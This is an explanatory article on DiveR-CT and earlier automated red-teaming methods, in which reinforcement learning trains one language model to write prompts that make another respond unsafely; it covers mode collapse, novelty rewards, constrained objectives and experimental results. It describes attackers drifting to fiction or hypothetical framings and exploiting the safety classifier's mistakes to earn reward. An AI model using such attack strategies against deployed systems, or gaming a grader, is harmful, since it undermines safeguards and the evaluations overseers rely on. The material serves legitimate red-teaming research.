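# DiveR-CT: diversity-enhanced automated red teaming with relaxed constraints

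## Automated red teaming and why trained attackers repeat themselves

DiveR-CT trains one language model to find many different prompts that make another respond unsafely. Seven researchers, six at Tsinghua University and one at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), posted the paper on arXiv in May 2024 and presented it as a poster that year at a safety workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The conference version, *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in April 2025.

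Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose, to find its failures before it reaches the public. For a language model, the red team writes prompts that might draw out insults, dangerous instructions or private data, and developers use the prompts that work to repair the model. People first did this by hand, which is slow and expensive and leaves gaps. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, gave the writing to a second language model instead. Their procedure is a loop with three parts:

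1. The attacker, a language model, writes a prompt.
2. The target, the model under test, responds to it.
3. A safety classifier, a third model, gives the probability that the response is unsafe.

Researchers usually grade an attacker by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of its prompts whose responses the safety classifier scores above 0.5.

The loop works even with an untrained attacker. Perez and colleagues used Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to attack a chatbot built on the same model. They gave Gopher the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and sampled half a million questions. About 3.7% of them, or 18,444, drew an offensive reply. Training the attacker raised that rate more than tenfold, but it also made the questions repetitive.

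### Why maximizing the score favours one prompt

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces an output and receives a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. Here the output is a prompt, and the reward comes from the safety classifier. Perez and colleagues used an RL algorithm called A2C. Most later work, including DiveR-CT, uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much a single update can change the model.

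Write $\pi$ for the attacker's probability distribution over prompts $x$, $p$ for the target, $y$ for its response and $R(y)$ for the unsafe score. The basic objective is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi,\; y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(y)\big].$$

The attacker's expected reward is an average of its prompts' scores, weighted by how often it uses each prompt, so it is highest when all the weight is on the top-scoring prompt. Suppose an attacker has found three prompts whose responses score 0.95, 0.94 and 0.90. Using them equally often gives an average of 0.93, while using only the first gives 0.95. The other two prompts are real failures of the target that a developer would want to know about, but using them lowers the attacker's average reward. Even if the prompts were exactly tied, any mixture of them would score the same, so the objective would not favor variety, and whichever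 prompt the attacker happened to sample early would be reinforced and come up more often.

*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) gives the same diagnosis and changes the training goal so that the attacker learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its score. In the example above, the attacker would use the three prompts about 34%, 34% and 32% of the time.

Perez and colleagues knew about the problem and added a KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the penalty lowers the attacker's reward as it drifts away from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, a standard calculation gives the best possible attacker:

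$$\pi^*(x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta},$$

where $R(x)$ is the average score that prompt $x$ obtains. A large $\beta$ keeps the attacker varied but close to its untrained self, which was a poor attacker. A small $\beta$ brings the collapse back. At $\beta = 0.001$, a value in use in later work, a gap of only 0.01 between two prompts' scores multiplies the odds of the better one by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Real training runs stop well short of this optimum, but they move towards it.

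The measurements from Perez and colleagues follow this pattern. Perez and colleagues weighted the KL penalty by $\alpha$ and the RL loss by $1-\alpha$, and lowered $\alpha$ in steps. The table reports Self-BLEU, which measures how many word sequences the questions share, so a higher number means more repetition.

| Attacker | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
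| Untrained | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| RL, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| RL, $\alpha = 0.35$ | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| RL, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |

With the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". They were versions of "If you were invisible, what would you do?", which reliably drew offensive replies from this chatbot. Researchers call it mode collapse when a trained model's output narrows to a few near-identical texts. The strongest of the three penalties produced much more varied questions, about as diverse and as hard as a set written by paid human adversaries. But these questions drew offensive replies only a third as often as those produced with the weakest penalty.

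### Adding rewards for novelty

A KL penalty keeps the attacker close to its starting point but does not push it towards prompts it has not tried. In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) argued that this requires a separate incentive, because even an attacker that stays random can cycle through a few prompts that have already worked. They adapted the incentive from curiosity-driven exploration, a branch of RL in which an agent earns extra reward for reaching situations it has not seen before. Their method, curiosity-driven red teaming (CRT), is the main point of comparison for DiveR-CT.

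CRT stores every prompt the attacker has produced so far in training. This store is the history, $\mathcal{X}$. At each step the attacker receives a seed text $z$, for instance three sample instructions, and writes a fourth. In the experiments on models that follow instructions, the full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x \mid z) + G(x) + \lambda_B B_{\text{SelfBLEU}}(x) + \lambda_C B_{\text{cos}}(x)\Big].$$

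- $R(y)$ is the unsafe score, as before.
- The KL term, with $\beta = 0.001$, keeps the prompts close to natural language.
- The third term is an entropy bonus. The less probable a prompt was under the attacker's own distribution, the larger the bonus, which favours a more random attacker. Its weight $\lambda_E$ is 0.01.
- $G(x)$ is a gibberish penalty: minus the probability, according to a separate public classifier, that the prompt is nonsense. Hong and colleagues wanted prompts that a person might plausibly type.
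- $B_{\text{SelfBLEU}}$ is a lexical novelty reward. It falls as the new prompt shares more word sequences with prompts in the history. Its weight is 1.0.
- $B_{\text{cos}}$ is a semantic novelty reward, for prompts whose meaning differs from earlier ones. Its weight is also 1.0.

The semantic reward depends on sentence embeddings. An embedding model $\phi$ turns a sentence into a list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 when they point the same way, 0 at a right angle, −1 when they are opposite. In the CRT paper the reward is a negative sum over the whole history:

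$$B_{\text{cos}}(x) = -\sum_{x' \in \mathcal{X}} \cos\big(\phi(x), \phi(x')\big).$$

Zhao and colleagues describe the same term as an average rather than a sum. A sum over tens of thousands of prompts would far outweigh the unsafe score, which never exceeds 1. Hong and colleagues' code probably does average, because they also say that their novelty rewards lie in the same range as the unsafe score, which would be unlikely with a raw sum. DiveR-CT replaces this term because, according to Zhao and colleagues, its signal fades as the history grows.

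Hong and colleagues tested whether simpler remedies would work. Raising $\beta$ made the prompts more diverse but produced fewer unsafe responses, and no setting did well on both. Sampling the attacker's words more randomly, at a temperature of 2.0 instead of 0.7, also did worse than CRT. The entropy bonus alone made the prompts slightly more varied in meaning but not in wording. Combining the bonus with both novelty rewards gave the most diverse prompts, with a similar rate of unsafe responses.

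The method's weakness is its sensitivity to the weights on novelty. Weights that are too high make the attacker pursue novelty instead of attacking, and weights that are too low let it repeat itself. Hong and colleagues used the same weights in all their experiments, but they warned that the right values can depend on the model and the task, and suggested adjusting them automatically in future work.

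### Evidence that the collapse persists

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, tested both approaches at OpenAI on a stronger target, GPT-4 Turbo. They trained three attackers per method and gave each one 654 attack goals not seen in training. They scored diversity from the cosine similarity between the resulting prompts, with higher scores for more varied sets. Plain RL reached a success rate of 0.96 with a diversity of 0.02, while an untrained attacker with one example to follow reached 0.01 and 0.24. The plain RL attacker's prompts in effect no longer depended on the goal. They almost always drew out some unsafe response, but never the specific one that the goal described.

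CRT fell in between, with a diversity of 0.08 and a success rate of 0.69 ± 0.42. The wide spread across three attackers suggests that at least one did far worse than the others. Beutel and colleagues add that CRT's prompts look fairly uniform to a human reader despite its better diversity score. They were promoting a rival method and used their own implementation of CRT, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Still, the instability fits what Hong and colleagues had said about the weights.

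More recent attackers use a different algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each prompt against others written for the same request, but they also lose variety during training. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained attackers at Microsoft that succeeded on about 90% of test requests against GPT-4.1, but training tended to narrow them to a small set of framings. The researchers tried two remedies that act on the randomness of individual words. One helped slightly but was hard to tune, and the other kept the word choice random without changing the dominant strategy. Because an attacker can word the same strategy in many ways, they think the fix has to reward new strategies.

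Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tried to reproduce and quantify that finding. The attacker, a mid-sized open model called Qwen2.5-14B, was rewarded only for success. The target, Phi-4-mini, kept training on the successful attacks, so it changed over the course of the experiment. After each attacker update, Tava had the attacker write eight prompts for each of 26 harmful requests, measured the average distance in meaning between prompts for the same request, and divided it by the figure for the untrained attacker. A value of 1 means the prompts are as varied as the untrained attacker's.

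After 12 rounds, diversity in the three runs stood at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. In two of the runs it had risen to as much as 1.66 times its starting value before falling. Over the same 12 rounds, the share of requests on which the first prompt succeeded against the original target rose from 0.04, 0.00 and 0.00 to 0.85, 0.58 and 0.77. Requests framed as fiction or as a hypothetical grew from 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63% in the last three.

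Some of the measured loss is due to prompt length. The attacker's prompts grew longer, and longer texts tend to be closer together in embedding space. Comparing prompts of similar length gives 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72 instead. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which can make the final results look better than they are. The runs cannot isolate the cause of the loss because none used a different reward or a fixed target. A loss of about a third is much smaller than the near-total collapse at OpenAI, but the two figures are not on the same scale because Tava compared prompts for the same request, while Beutel and colleagues compared prompts across many goals. A companion study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), found that updating the target delays the narrowing, but this seems to do little else, since the study's training arms had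 converged by iteration 24.

### DiveR-CT's case against maximizing the score

CRT adds novelty to the objective but still tries to maximize the unsafe score. Zhao and colleagues object to maximizing the score for three reasons.

An attacker that maximizes its score neglects milder failures. It will drop a prompt whose response scores 0.6, which already counts as a successful attack, for one that scores 0.99. The reward that Perez and colleagues used, $-\log(1-r)$, where $r$ is the classifier's probability, makes this worse because going from 0.90 to 0.99 adds as much reward as going from 0 to 0.90. The classifier's output is a probability, not a rating of harm, so a 0.6 can mean a mild insult or a serious one classified with low confidence, and a developer would want to see either.

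Maximizing the score also narrows the search. Once the attacker has a prompt that works, trying unfamiliar ones risks a lower score, and the novelty rewards have to outweigh that loss throughout training.

The last complaint is overoptimization. An attacker continually trained to raise a classifier's score will eventually do so by exploiting the classifier's mistakes. The CRT paper contains a likely example. Hong and colleagues report 196 successful prompts against LLaMA2-7b-chat, a model fine-tuned to avoid toxic replies. One of them is "if I could be a doctor, what would it be?" The target politely told the user that they were a language model and that a medical career was not feasible. That reply is confused but hardly seems toxic, yet the classifier put the probability of toxicity at 94%. Beutel and colleagues describe the same risk as an open problem for the field, since an attacker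 can earn its reward by finding weaknesses in the grader as easily as in the target. DiveR-CT therefore sets a level that the average unsafe score has to reach, and does not reward the attacker for exceeding it.

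## How DiveR-CT works and the mathematical case for it

DiveR-CT keeps most of CRT's parts but turns the unsafe score and the gibberish penalty into constraints that the attacker has to meet. The novelty rewards, the entropy bonus and the KL term stay in the objective. DiveR-CT also changes the semantic novelty reward to compare a new prompt only with the most similar prompts in the history.

### The constrained objective

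Write $J(\pi)$ for what the attacker still maximizes:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[B_{\text{near}}(x) + B_{\text{SelfBLEU}}(x) - \beta_E \log \pi(x \mid z) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(x \mid z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid z)}\Big].$$

Here $B_{\text{near}}$ is the new semantic reward, and the other terms are CRT's lexical reward, entropy bonus and KL penalty. Let $U(\pi)$ be the average unsafe score of the target's responses, and $Q(\pi)$ the average probability that a prompt is gibberish. With the middle of the three thresholds that Zhao and colleagues tested, the problem is

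$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(\pi) \ge 0.7, \quad Q(\pi) \le 0.1.$$

DiveR-CT expresses both limits as costs that must not exceed a threshold. The safety cost of a response is the negative of its unsafe score, so a safety threshold $d_{\text{safe}}$ of −0.7 requires an average unsafe score of at least 0.7.

Constraints usually remove options, but DiveR-CT gives the attacker more freedom by requiring an average unsafe score of at least 0.7 instead of the highest possible score. In the earlier example, the responses to three prompts score 0.95, 0.94 and 0.90. Any mixture of these prompts averages at least 0.90 and meets the constraint, so the attacker can choose how often to use each one based on novelty. It can also try some unfamiliar prompts that may fail.

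The approach has a precursor in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, in which Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained the small language model GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with two automatic scores as rewards. They first found the point at which raising each score further began to worsen the text on a separate set of quality metrics. One of their methods then kept the model as close as possible to the original while requiring both scores to reach those points, and it did better than ordinary PPO. DiveR-CT uses the same kind of constraint and adds novelty to the objective. Its thresholds have a weaker basis, because Zhao and colleagues chose round numbers (0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) and did not measure where their safety classifier stops being reliable.

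Moskovitz and colleagues also suggested that constraints might help against mode collapse. An ordinary RL problem always has a best policy that does the same thing every time in a given situation, but a constrained problem may require one that chooses at random. Suppose an attacker must average a score of at least 0.7 and has two prompts, a dull one that scores 1.0 and a more novel one that scores 0.4. Using only the novel prompt violates the constraint, and using only the dull one gives up more novelty than the constraint requires. The best choice is to use each half the time, which averages exactly 0.7.

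### What a limit on the average permits

Zhao and colleagues want an attack scoring 0.83 to count as much as one scoring 0.96. Their general formula applies the limits to every prompt and response, but their algorithm enforces them only on average. Dai, Pan and colleagues made the same change in *Safe RLHF* (2023), where they trained a chatbot to be helpful while limiting the harm in its replies. They did so because RL has no straightforward way to guarantee that every possible response stays within a limit.

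The change undercuts that aim. Ten prompts at 0.7 meet the limit exactly, and so do seven at 1.0 with three at 0, even though the first set has an ASR of 100% and the second 70%. High scores also remain useful because they offset low ones. A prompt at 1.0 allows another to score as low as 0.4, while one at 0.83 allows only 0.57.

The actual runs look more like the second set. With the threshold at −0.7, about 69% of the prompts succeeded, whereas prompts that all scored close to 0.7 would have succeeded almost always.

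A limit on the share of responses scoring above 0.5 would have fitted the stated aim better, since responses scoring 0.83 and 0.96 would each count as one success. PPO could handle such a limit because it does not need the score to be a smooth function of the text. However, early in training, when hardly any responses score above 0.5, the attacker would learn nothing from responses that score just below it.

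### Turning the limits into moving weights

PPO maximizes a single quantity, so it cannot take a limit directly. The standard remedy is to give each constraint a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises while the constraint is violated and falls once it is met. The problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\lambda_{\text{safe}},\, \lambda_{\text{gib}} \ge 0}\; J(\pi) - \lambda_{\text{safe}}\big(0.7 - U(\pi)\big) - \lambda_{\text{gib}}\big(Q(\pi) - 0.1\big).$$

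This is the same problem, as the minimum over $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ for a fixed attacker shows. If the average unsafe score is 0.5, the first bracket is 0.2, and raising $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ lowers the expression without bound. If the average is 0.8, the bracket is −0.1, so any positive $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ raises the expression and the minimum is at $\lambda_{\text{safe}} = 0$. The same holds for gibberish. The minimum is therefore minus infinity for an attacker that breaks either limit and $J(\pi)$ for one that meets both, so the outer maximization finds the highest $J$ among the attackers that meet both limits.

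Now hold the multipliers fixed instead. The constants 0.7 and 0.1 no longer matter, and the attacker maximizes

$$J(\pi) + \lambda_{\text{safe}}\, U(\pi) - \lambda_{\text{gib}}\, Q(\pi).$$

Apart from the new semantic reward, this is CRT's objective with $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ as the weight on the unsafe score. At any given moment, DiveR-CT therefore still rewards a response scoring 0.96 more than one scoring 0.83, by $0.13\,\lambda_{\text{safe}}$. Unlike in CRT, the weight changes during training. Hong and colleagues had suggested adjusting CRT's weights automatically, and the multipliers are one way to do this. A developer picks the level of unsafe responses, and training finds the weight that produces it.

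### One training step

Each step has six parts:

1. The attacker writes one prompt for each of 256 seed texts, and the target responds to all 256.
2. The safety classifier scores the responses. Other models supply the gibberish probability and the sentence embedding of each prompt, and a comparison with the history gives the two novelty rewards.
3. Three predictors, known as critics, estimate what the attacker could have expected for the novelty objective, the safety cost and the gibberish cost. The difference between the actual and the expected value is the advantage. A positive safety-cost advantage means that the response was safer than expected.
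4. The algorithm combines the three advantages into one:

$$A = \frac{A_J - \lambda_{\text{safe}} A_{\text{safe}} - \lambda_{\text{gib}} A_{\text{gib}}}{1 + \lambda_{\text{safe}} + \lambda_{\text{gib}}}.$$

5. PPO goes over the batch four times and makes prompts with a positive combined advantage more likely.
6. The multipliers change according to the batch's average costs, and the 256 prompts join the history.

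The denominator in part 4 keeps the updates from growing with the multipliers. Both multipliers start at 1, which gives each advantage a weight of one third. If $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ rises to 10 while $\lambda_{\text{gib}}$ stays at 1, the safety cost gets 83% of the weight and the novelty objective gets 8%.

The rule for updating a multiplier is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda\, e^{\alpha \lambda v},$$

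where $\alpha = 0.2$ is a learning rate and $v$ is the violation, the batch's average cost minus the threshold. Dai and colleagues use the same rule. Suppose that $\lambda_{\text{safe}} = 1$ and $d_{\text{safe}} = -0.7$, and ignore momentum, a small carry-over from earlier updates. If the average unsafe score is 0.5, the violation is $-0.5 + 0.7 = 0.2$, and the multiplier rises to $e^{0.04}$, or about 1.04. If the average is 0.8, the violation is −0.1, and the multiplier falls to $e^{-0.02}$, or about 0.98.

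Because $\lambda$ also appears in the exponent, a large multiplier changes faster than a small one. At the start of training, when the average unsafe score is near 0, the violation is about 0.7. Starting from 1, the multiplier passes 2 after four updates and 7 after seven, then reaches its maximum of 10 on the eighth. This matches Zhao and colleagues' report that the multiplier rises quickly to its maximum and is off their chart for about the first 200 steps of a 2,000-step run. For roughly the first tenth of training, the attacker is therefore under much stronger pressure to raise its unsafe score than in CRT, where the weight is 1, and it becomes free to pursue novelty only after it has learned to attack.

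### Oscillation

After this initial phase, the average safety cost continues to oscillate around its threshold, and the multiplier follows with a short delay. While the attacker meets the limit, the multiplier shrinks and novelty gains influence. The attacker then drifts until its unsafe score drops below the required level, and the multiplier grows and pushes the score back up.

This is a defect in most safe RL because a robot that keeps crossing a safety limit is dangerous even if it complies on average. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation for a safe-RL software library, lists overshoot as a known problem. *Augmented Lagrangian-Guided Diffusion* (2026) links oscillating multipliers to unstable training, but mainly in algorithms that learn from data collected by older versions of the model. PPO largely avoids using such data.

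Zhao and colleagues think the oscillation helps in their case. They want the prompts rather than the final attacker, so it does little harm if the attacker spends part of the run below the limit. They conjecture that each dip lets the attacker leave a topic it has exhausted, and that by the time the multiplier pushes it back towards eliciting unsafe responses, the novelty rewards have steered it to a different topic.

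Moskovitz and colleagues note a theoretical result that supports the first half of this argument. Under idealized conditions that neural networks do not meet, the average of the policies over training converges to a solution, although the last policy may not. A red team that collects prompts throughout training cares about something close to that average.

The reset conjecture is untested. Testing it would require a run with the waves damped and everything else unchanged, for example with a much smaller learning rate for the multipliers. Zhao and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.005, 0.1 and 0.2 and found minimal differences. If resets drove the diversity, this fortyfold change would probably have mattered more, although they do not report how it affected the waves. Their closest other comparison is CRT with the new semantic reward and a fixed weight on the unsafe score. Its prompts were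 less diverse than DiveR-CT's, but it also treats gibberish differently, so the comparison cannot show whether resets caused the difference.

### Errors in the published formulas

Some formulas in the DiveR-CT paper cannot match the training Zhao and colleagues ran, so anyone who implements the method from the formulas alone will have problems.

DiveR-CT defines the gibberish cost as minus the probability that a prompt is clean text. This cost lies between −1 and 0, so it would always satisfy the limit of 0.1, and the gibberish multiplier would only shrink. But the paper reports that this multiplier rises and falls in small waves, and its table of settings contains an option named "not_clean". The runs probably used the probability that a prompt is *not* clean, as in the constraint above, for which a limit of 0.1 makes sense.

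The formula for the combined advantage has a plus sign in front of the costs. As written, a rising $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ would push the attacker towards eliciting safer responses, which contradicts the paper's Lagrangian. Moskovitz and colleagues correctly use a plus sign because their constraints are on scores that should be high, while Dai and colleagues subtract the term because their constraint is on a cost. The attackers in the DiveR-CT experiments did learn to attack, so the mistake is almost certainly in the notation and not in the training.

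The paper also gives two values for the cap on the multipliers. In the text, the cap is the denominator $1 + \lambda_{\text{safe}} + \lambda_{\text{gib}}$. This is always larger than either multiplier, so it could slow a sudden jump but never stop a steady rise. In the table of settings, the cap is 10, which fits the early plateau much better. The same table gives the entropy bonus a weight of 0.001, a tenth of the value in the CRT paper, although Zhao and colleagues write that they kept CRT's default weights. This discrepancy could slightly affect the comparison between DiveR-CT and CRT.

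### Why CRT's semantic reward fades

Let $u(x)$ be the embedding of prompt $x$ scaled to length 1, so that the cosine similarity of two prompts is the dot product of their vectors. With $t$ prompts in the history, CRT's reward in its averaged form is

$$-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} u(x)\cdot u(x_i) \;=\; -\,u(x)\cdot m, \qquad m = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} u(x_i).$$

The reward depends on the prompts in the history only through their mean vector $m$, so two very different histories with the same mean give every new prompt the same reward. The attacker gets the highest reward by moving directly away from $m$, and since $m$ hardly moves once the history is long, the best direction hardly changes either. In Zhao and colleagues' plots of the embeddings, the CRT runs do extend mostly in one direction.

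An attacker that has found a prompt far from the mean can keep using it at almost no cost. Suppose the prompt has an average similarity of $s$ to the history, for a reward of $-s$. After one copy joins the history, the reward for writing it again is

$$-\frac{ts + 1}{t+1} \;=\; -s - \frac{1-s}{t+1}.$$

Since $s$ lies between −1 and 1, the reward falls by at most $2/(t+1)$, so the penalty for a repeat shrinks towards zero as the history grows. Zhao and colleagues derive essentially this bound in an appendix, for near copies as well as exact ones.

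DiveR-CT's reward averages over only the $k = 16$ stored prompts most similar to the new one, a set written here as $\mathcal{N}_{16}(x)$:

$$B_{\text{near}}(x) = -\frac{1}{16}\sum_{x' \in \mathcal{N}_{16}(x)} u(x)\cdot u(x').$$

A stored copy of a prompt has a similarity of 1, so it enters this set and displaces the least similar neighbour. The table tracks one prompt under both rewards. The history holds 10,000 other prompts, whose average similarity to this one is 0.1. The 16 nearest have a similarity of 0.3.

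| Copies already in the history | CRT's reward | DiveR-CT's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1000 | −0.300 |
| 1 | −0.1001 | −0.344 |
| 8 | −0.1007 | −0.650 |
| 16 | −0.1014 | −1.000 |
| 1,000 | −0.1818 | −1.000 |

DiveR-CT's reward is at its minimum when the history holds 16 copies, and a collapsed attacker would produce that many within a single batch of 256. CRT's reward eventually falls too, as the last row shows, but the number of copies needed grows in proportion to the size of the history. Halfway through a run, the history holds 256,000 prompts, and a full batch of copies would lower CRT's reward only from −0.1 to −0.1009.

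The argument overstates CRT's problem in one respect, because CRT's lexical novelty reward already penalizes word-for-word repetition, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it adapts well. The weakness they identify matters most for paraphrases, which repeat the same meaning in new words.

The proof shows that DiveR-CT quickly penalizes an attacker for repeating a meaning. It does not support Zhao and colleagues' further claim that the reward ensures thorough coverage of the semantic space, because it covers only an attacker that keeps repeating the same meaning. The falling reward pushes the attacker to try something different, but the attacker may still not find the other kinds of prompts that make the target fail.

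Embedding distance is also an imperfect measure of whether two prompts expose different failures. Asking for a cruel joke about dentists and asking for one about bakers differ in topic but probably exploit the same weakness. Two framings of one dangerous request can have similar embeddings even though the target model refuses one and answers the other. Because the history includes failed prompts, 16 unsuccessful attempts at a topic lower the reward for a 17th that might have worked.

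## Controlled experiments on the diversity and success of the attacks

Zhao and colleagues compared DiveR-CT with CRT, plain RL and an untrained attacker, in a setup close to the CRT paper's. The attacker and the target started as the same model, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Alpaca, a public set of instructions with answers. They then trained only the attacker.

The seed texts are lists of three random Alpaca instructions. The attacker's prompts can be up to 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the target's reply stops after 20 tokens. The safety classifier, a hate speech detector called ToxiGen-RoBERTa, scores only the reply, not the prompt. Each run produces 512,000 prompts. Zhao and colleagues ran every method three times with different random seeds.

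More diverse attacks usually succeed less often. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* gives one reason: attacks closest to earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than attacks closest to earlier failures. An attacker that avoids repeating itself therefore misses some attacks that would probably have worked, and a method can look diverse only because its attacks are weaker. To make the comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues ran DiveR-CT at three safety thresholds and adjusted CRT's weight on the unsafe score until its ASR roughly matched.

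### How the experiments measure diversity

The main measures cover only the successful prompts:

- **Self-BLEU diversity** is one minus the average overlap in word sequences between each prompt and the others. Higher means more varied, the reverse of the Self-BLEU figures from Perez and colleagues.
- **Mean semantic distance** is one minus the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of two prompts.
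- **The Vendi score** estimates how many effectively different prompts a sample contains. Zhao and colleagues computed one version from word sequences (Vendi-ngram) and one from embeddings (Vendi-semantic).

To compute a Vendi score for $n$ prompts, take the table of similarities between all pairs, divide it by $n$ and find its eigenvalues $\mu_i$, which add up to 1. The score is

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mu_i \log \mu_i\Big).$$

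The score ranges from 1, when all the prompts are identical (one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0), to $n$, when no two prompts have anything in common (every eigenvalue is $1/n$). The published scores are all below 1, so Zhao and colleagues probably divided them by the sample size of 1,000 prompts. A published score of 0.076 would then mean about 76 effectively different prompts per thousand.

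The Vendi score is much harder to inflate than the mean distance. Suppose an attacker writes only two unrelated prompts, 500 times each. Its Vendi score is 2 out of a possible 1,000, but its mean semantic distance is about 0.5, higher than that of any method in the experiments.

Both semantic measures use the same embedding model that supplied the novelty rewards, so CRT and DiveR-CT were trained on something close to the measures used to evaluate them. Evaluating with a second embedding model would have been a useful check.

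### Results at matched success rates

The table gives averages over three runs with standard errors. The number after CRT is its weight on the unsafe score, and the number after DiveR-CT is its safety threshold.

| Method | ASR | Vendi-semantic | Mean semantic distance | Vendi-ngram | Self-BLEU diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RL | 0.885 ± 0.014 | 0.010 ± 0.000 | 0.031 ± 0.007 | 0.004 ± 0.000 | 0.037 ± 0.014 |
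| CRT, 1.0 | 0.868 ± 0.013 | 0.076 ± 0.012 | 0.360 ± 0.024 | 0.526 ± 0.154 | 0.570 ± 0.056 |
| DiveR-CT, −0.9 | 0.869 ± 0.007 | 0.110 ± 0.011 | 0.378 ± 0.012 | 0.728 ± 0.106 | 0.746 ± 0.047 |
| CRT, 0.4 | 0.692 ± 0.028 | 0.084 ± 0.004 | 0.363 ± 0.008 | 0.559 ± 0.149 | 0.802 ± 0.021 |
| DiveR-CT, −0.7 | 0.686 ± 0.005 | 0.123 ± 0.012 | 0.391 ± 0.022 | 0.964 ± 0.014 | 0.834 ± 0.024 |
| CRT, 0.3 | 0.444 ± 0.055 | 0.083 ± 0.017 | 0.355 ± 0.040 | 0.767 ± 0.113 | 0.829 ± 0.020 |
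| DiveR-CT, −0.5 | 0.485 ± 0.003 | 0.128 ± 0.005 | 0.402 ± 0.010 | 0.969 ± 0.010 | 0.843 ± 0.016 |

DiveR-CT's ASR was close to the required average, at 0.869, 0.686 and 0.485 for thresholds of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Changing CRT's weight affected its ASR much less predictably. Lowering the weight from 1.0 to 0.4 reduced the ASR by 18 percentage points, and lowering it by another 0.1 reduced the ASR by another 25 points. CRT's ASR also varied more between runs.

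DiveR-CT has a higher average than CRT in all twelve diversity comparisons. Its Vendi-semantic score is 45% higher at the top level of attack success rate, 46% higher at the middle level and 54% higher at the bottom level.

The error ranges overlap in half of the twelve comparisons, including all three for mean semantic distance. The Vendi-semantic ranges never overlap, and the gaps are 2.1 to 3.1 times their combined standard error. With three runs per method, a gap must be at least 2.8 times the combined standard error to be significant at the usual 5% level in a t-test, so only the comparison at the middle level could be significant on its own. The agreement across all three levels is better evidence than the result at any one of them.

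The untrained attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time. Its successful prompts supposedly varied a lot in wording (a Vendi-ngram score of 0.659) but hardly at all in meaning (a mean distance of 0.018). These two diversity figures are hard to reconcile.

Zhao and colleagues also used two measures that depend less on prompt length. Distinct-k is the share of sequences of k words that are unique, and entropy-k measures how evenly the sequences are spread. They write that DiveR-CT "consistently outperforms" the other methods on both, but at the middle level CRT leads on distinct-3 (0.673 to 0.648) and entropy-3 (20.42 to 20.31), and the two are practically tied on distinct-2. DiveR-CT's prompts were slightly longer than the other methods' at every level, which may explain part of its lead on the other word-based measures.

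Zhao and colleagues also measured how closely the prompts resembled toxic questions in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. DiveR-CT's prompts shared more wording with these questions than CRT's did (0.070 against 0.040 at the middle level), but less than the untrained attacker's did (0.170). Both methods apparently moved the attacker away from the kind of question in the dataset, though DiveR-CT did so less.

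### Which change matters more

DiveR-CT differs from CRT in its constraints and in its neighbour reward, which compares a new prompt only with the 16 most similar ones in the history. Zhao and colleagues tested versions with only one of these changes.

| Version | ASR | Vendi-ngram | Mean semantic distance | Vendi-semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRT, 0.4 | 0.692 | 0.559 | 0.363 | 0.084 |
| Constraints with whole-history reward | 0.692 | 0.896 | 0.411 | 0.117 |
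| Full DiveR-CT, −0.7 | 0.686 | 0.964 | 0.391 | 0.123 |
| CRT, 0.3 | 0.444 | 0.767 | 0.355 | 0.083 |
| CRT with neighbour reward | 0.481 | 0.848 | 0.387 | 0.102 |
| Full DiveR-CT, −0.5 | 0.485 | 0.969 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

At an ASR of about 0.69, adding the constraints raises Vendi-semantic by 0.033, and then adding the neighbour reward raises it by 0.006, which is within the error. At an ASR of about 0.48, adding the neighbour reward first raises it by 0.019, and then adding the constraints raises it by 0.026. The constraints therefore seem to contribute more, even though Zhao and colleagues' mathematical proof concerns the neighbour reward. It is unclear how much more, because the two changes were added in a different order at each ASR. Testing each change on its own at the same ASR would show the size of the difference.

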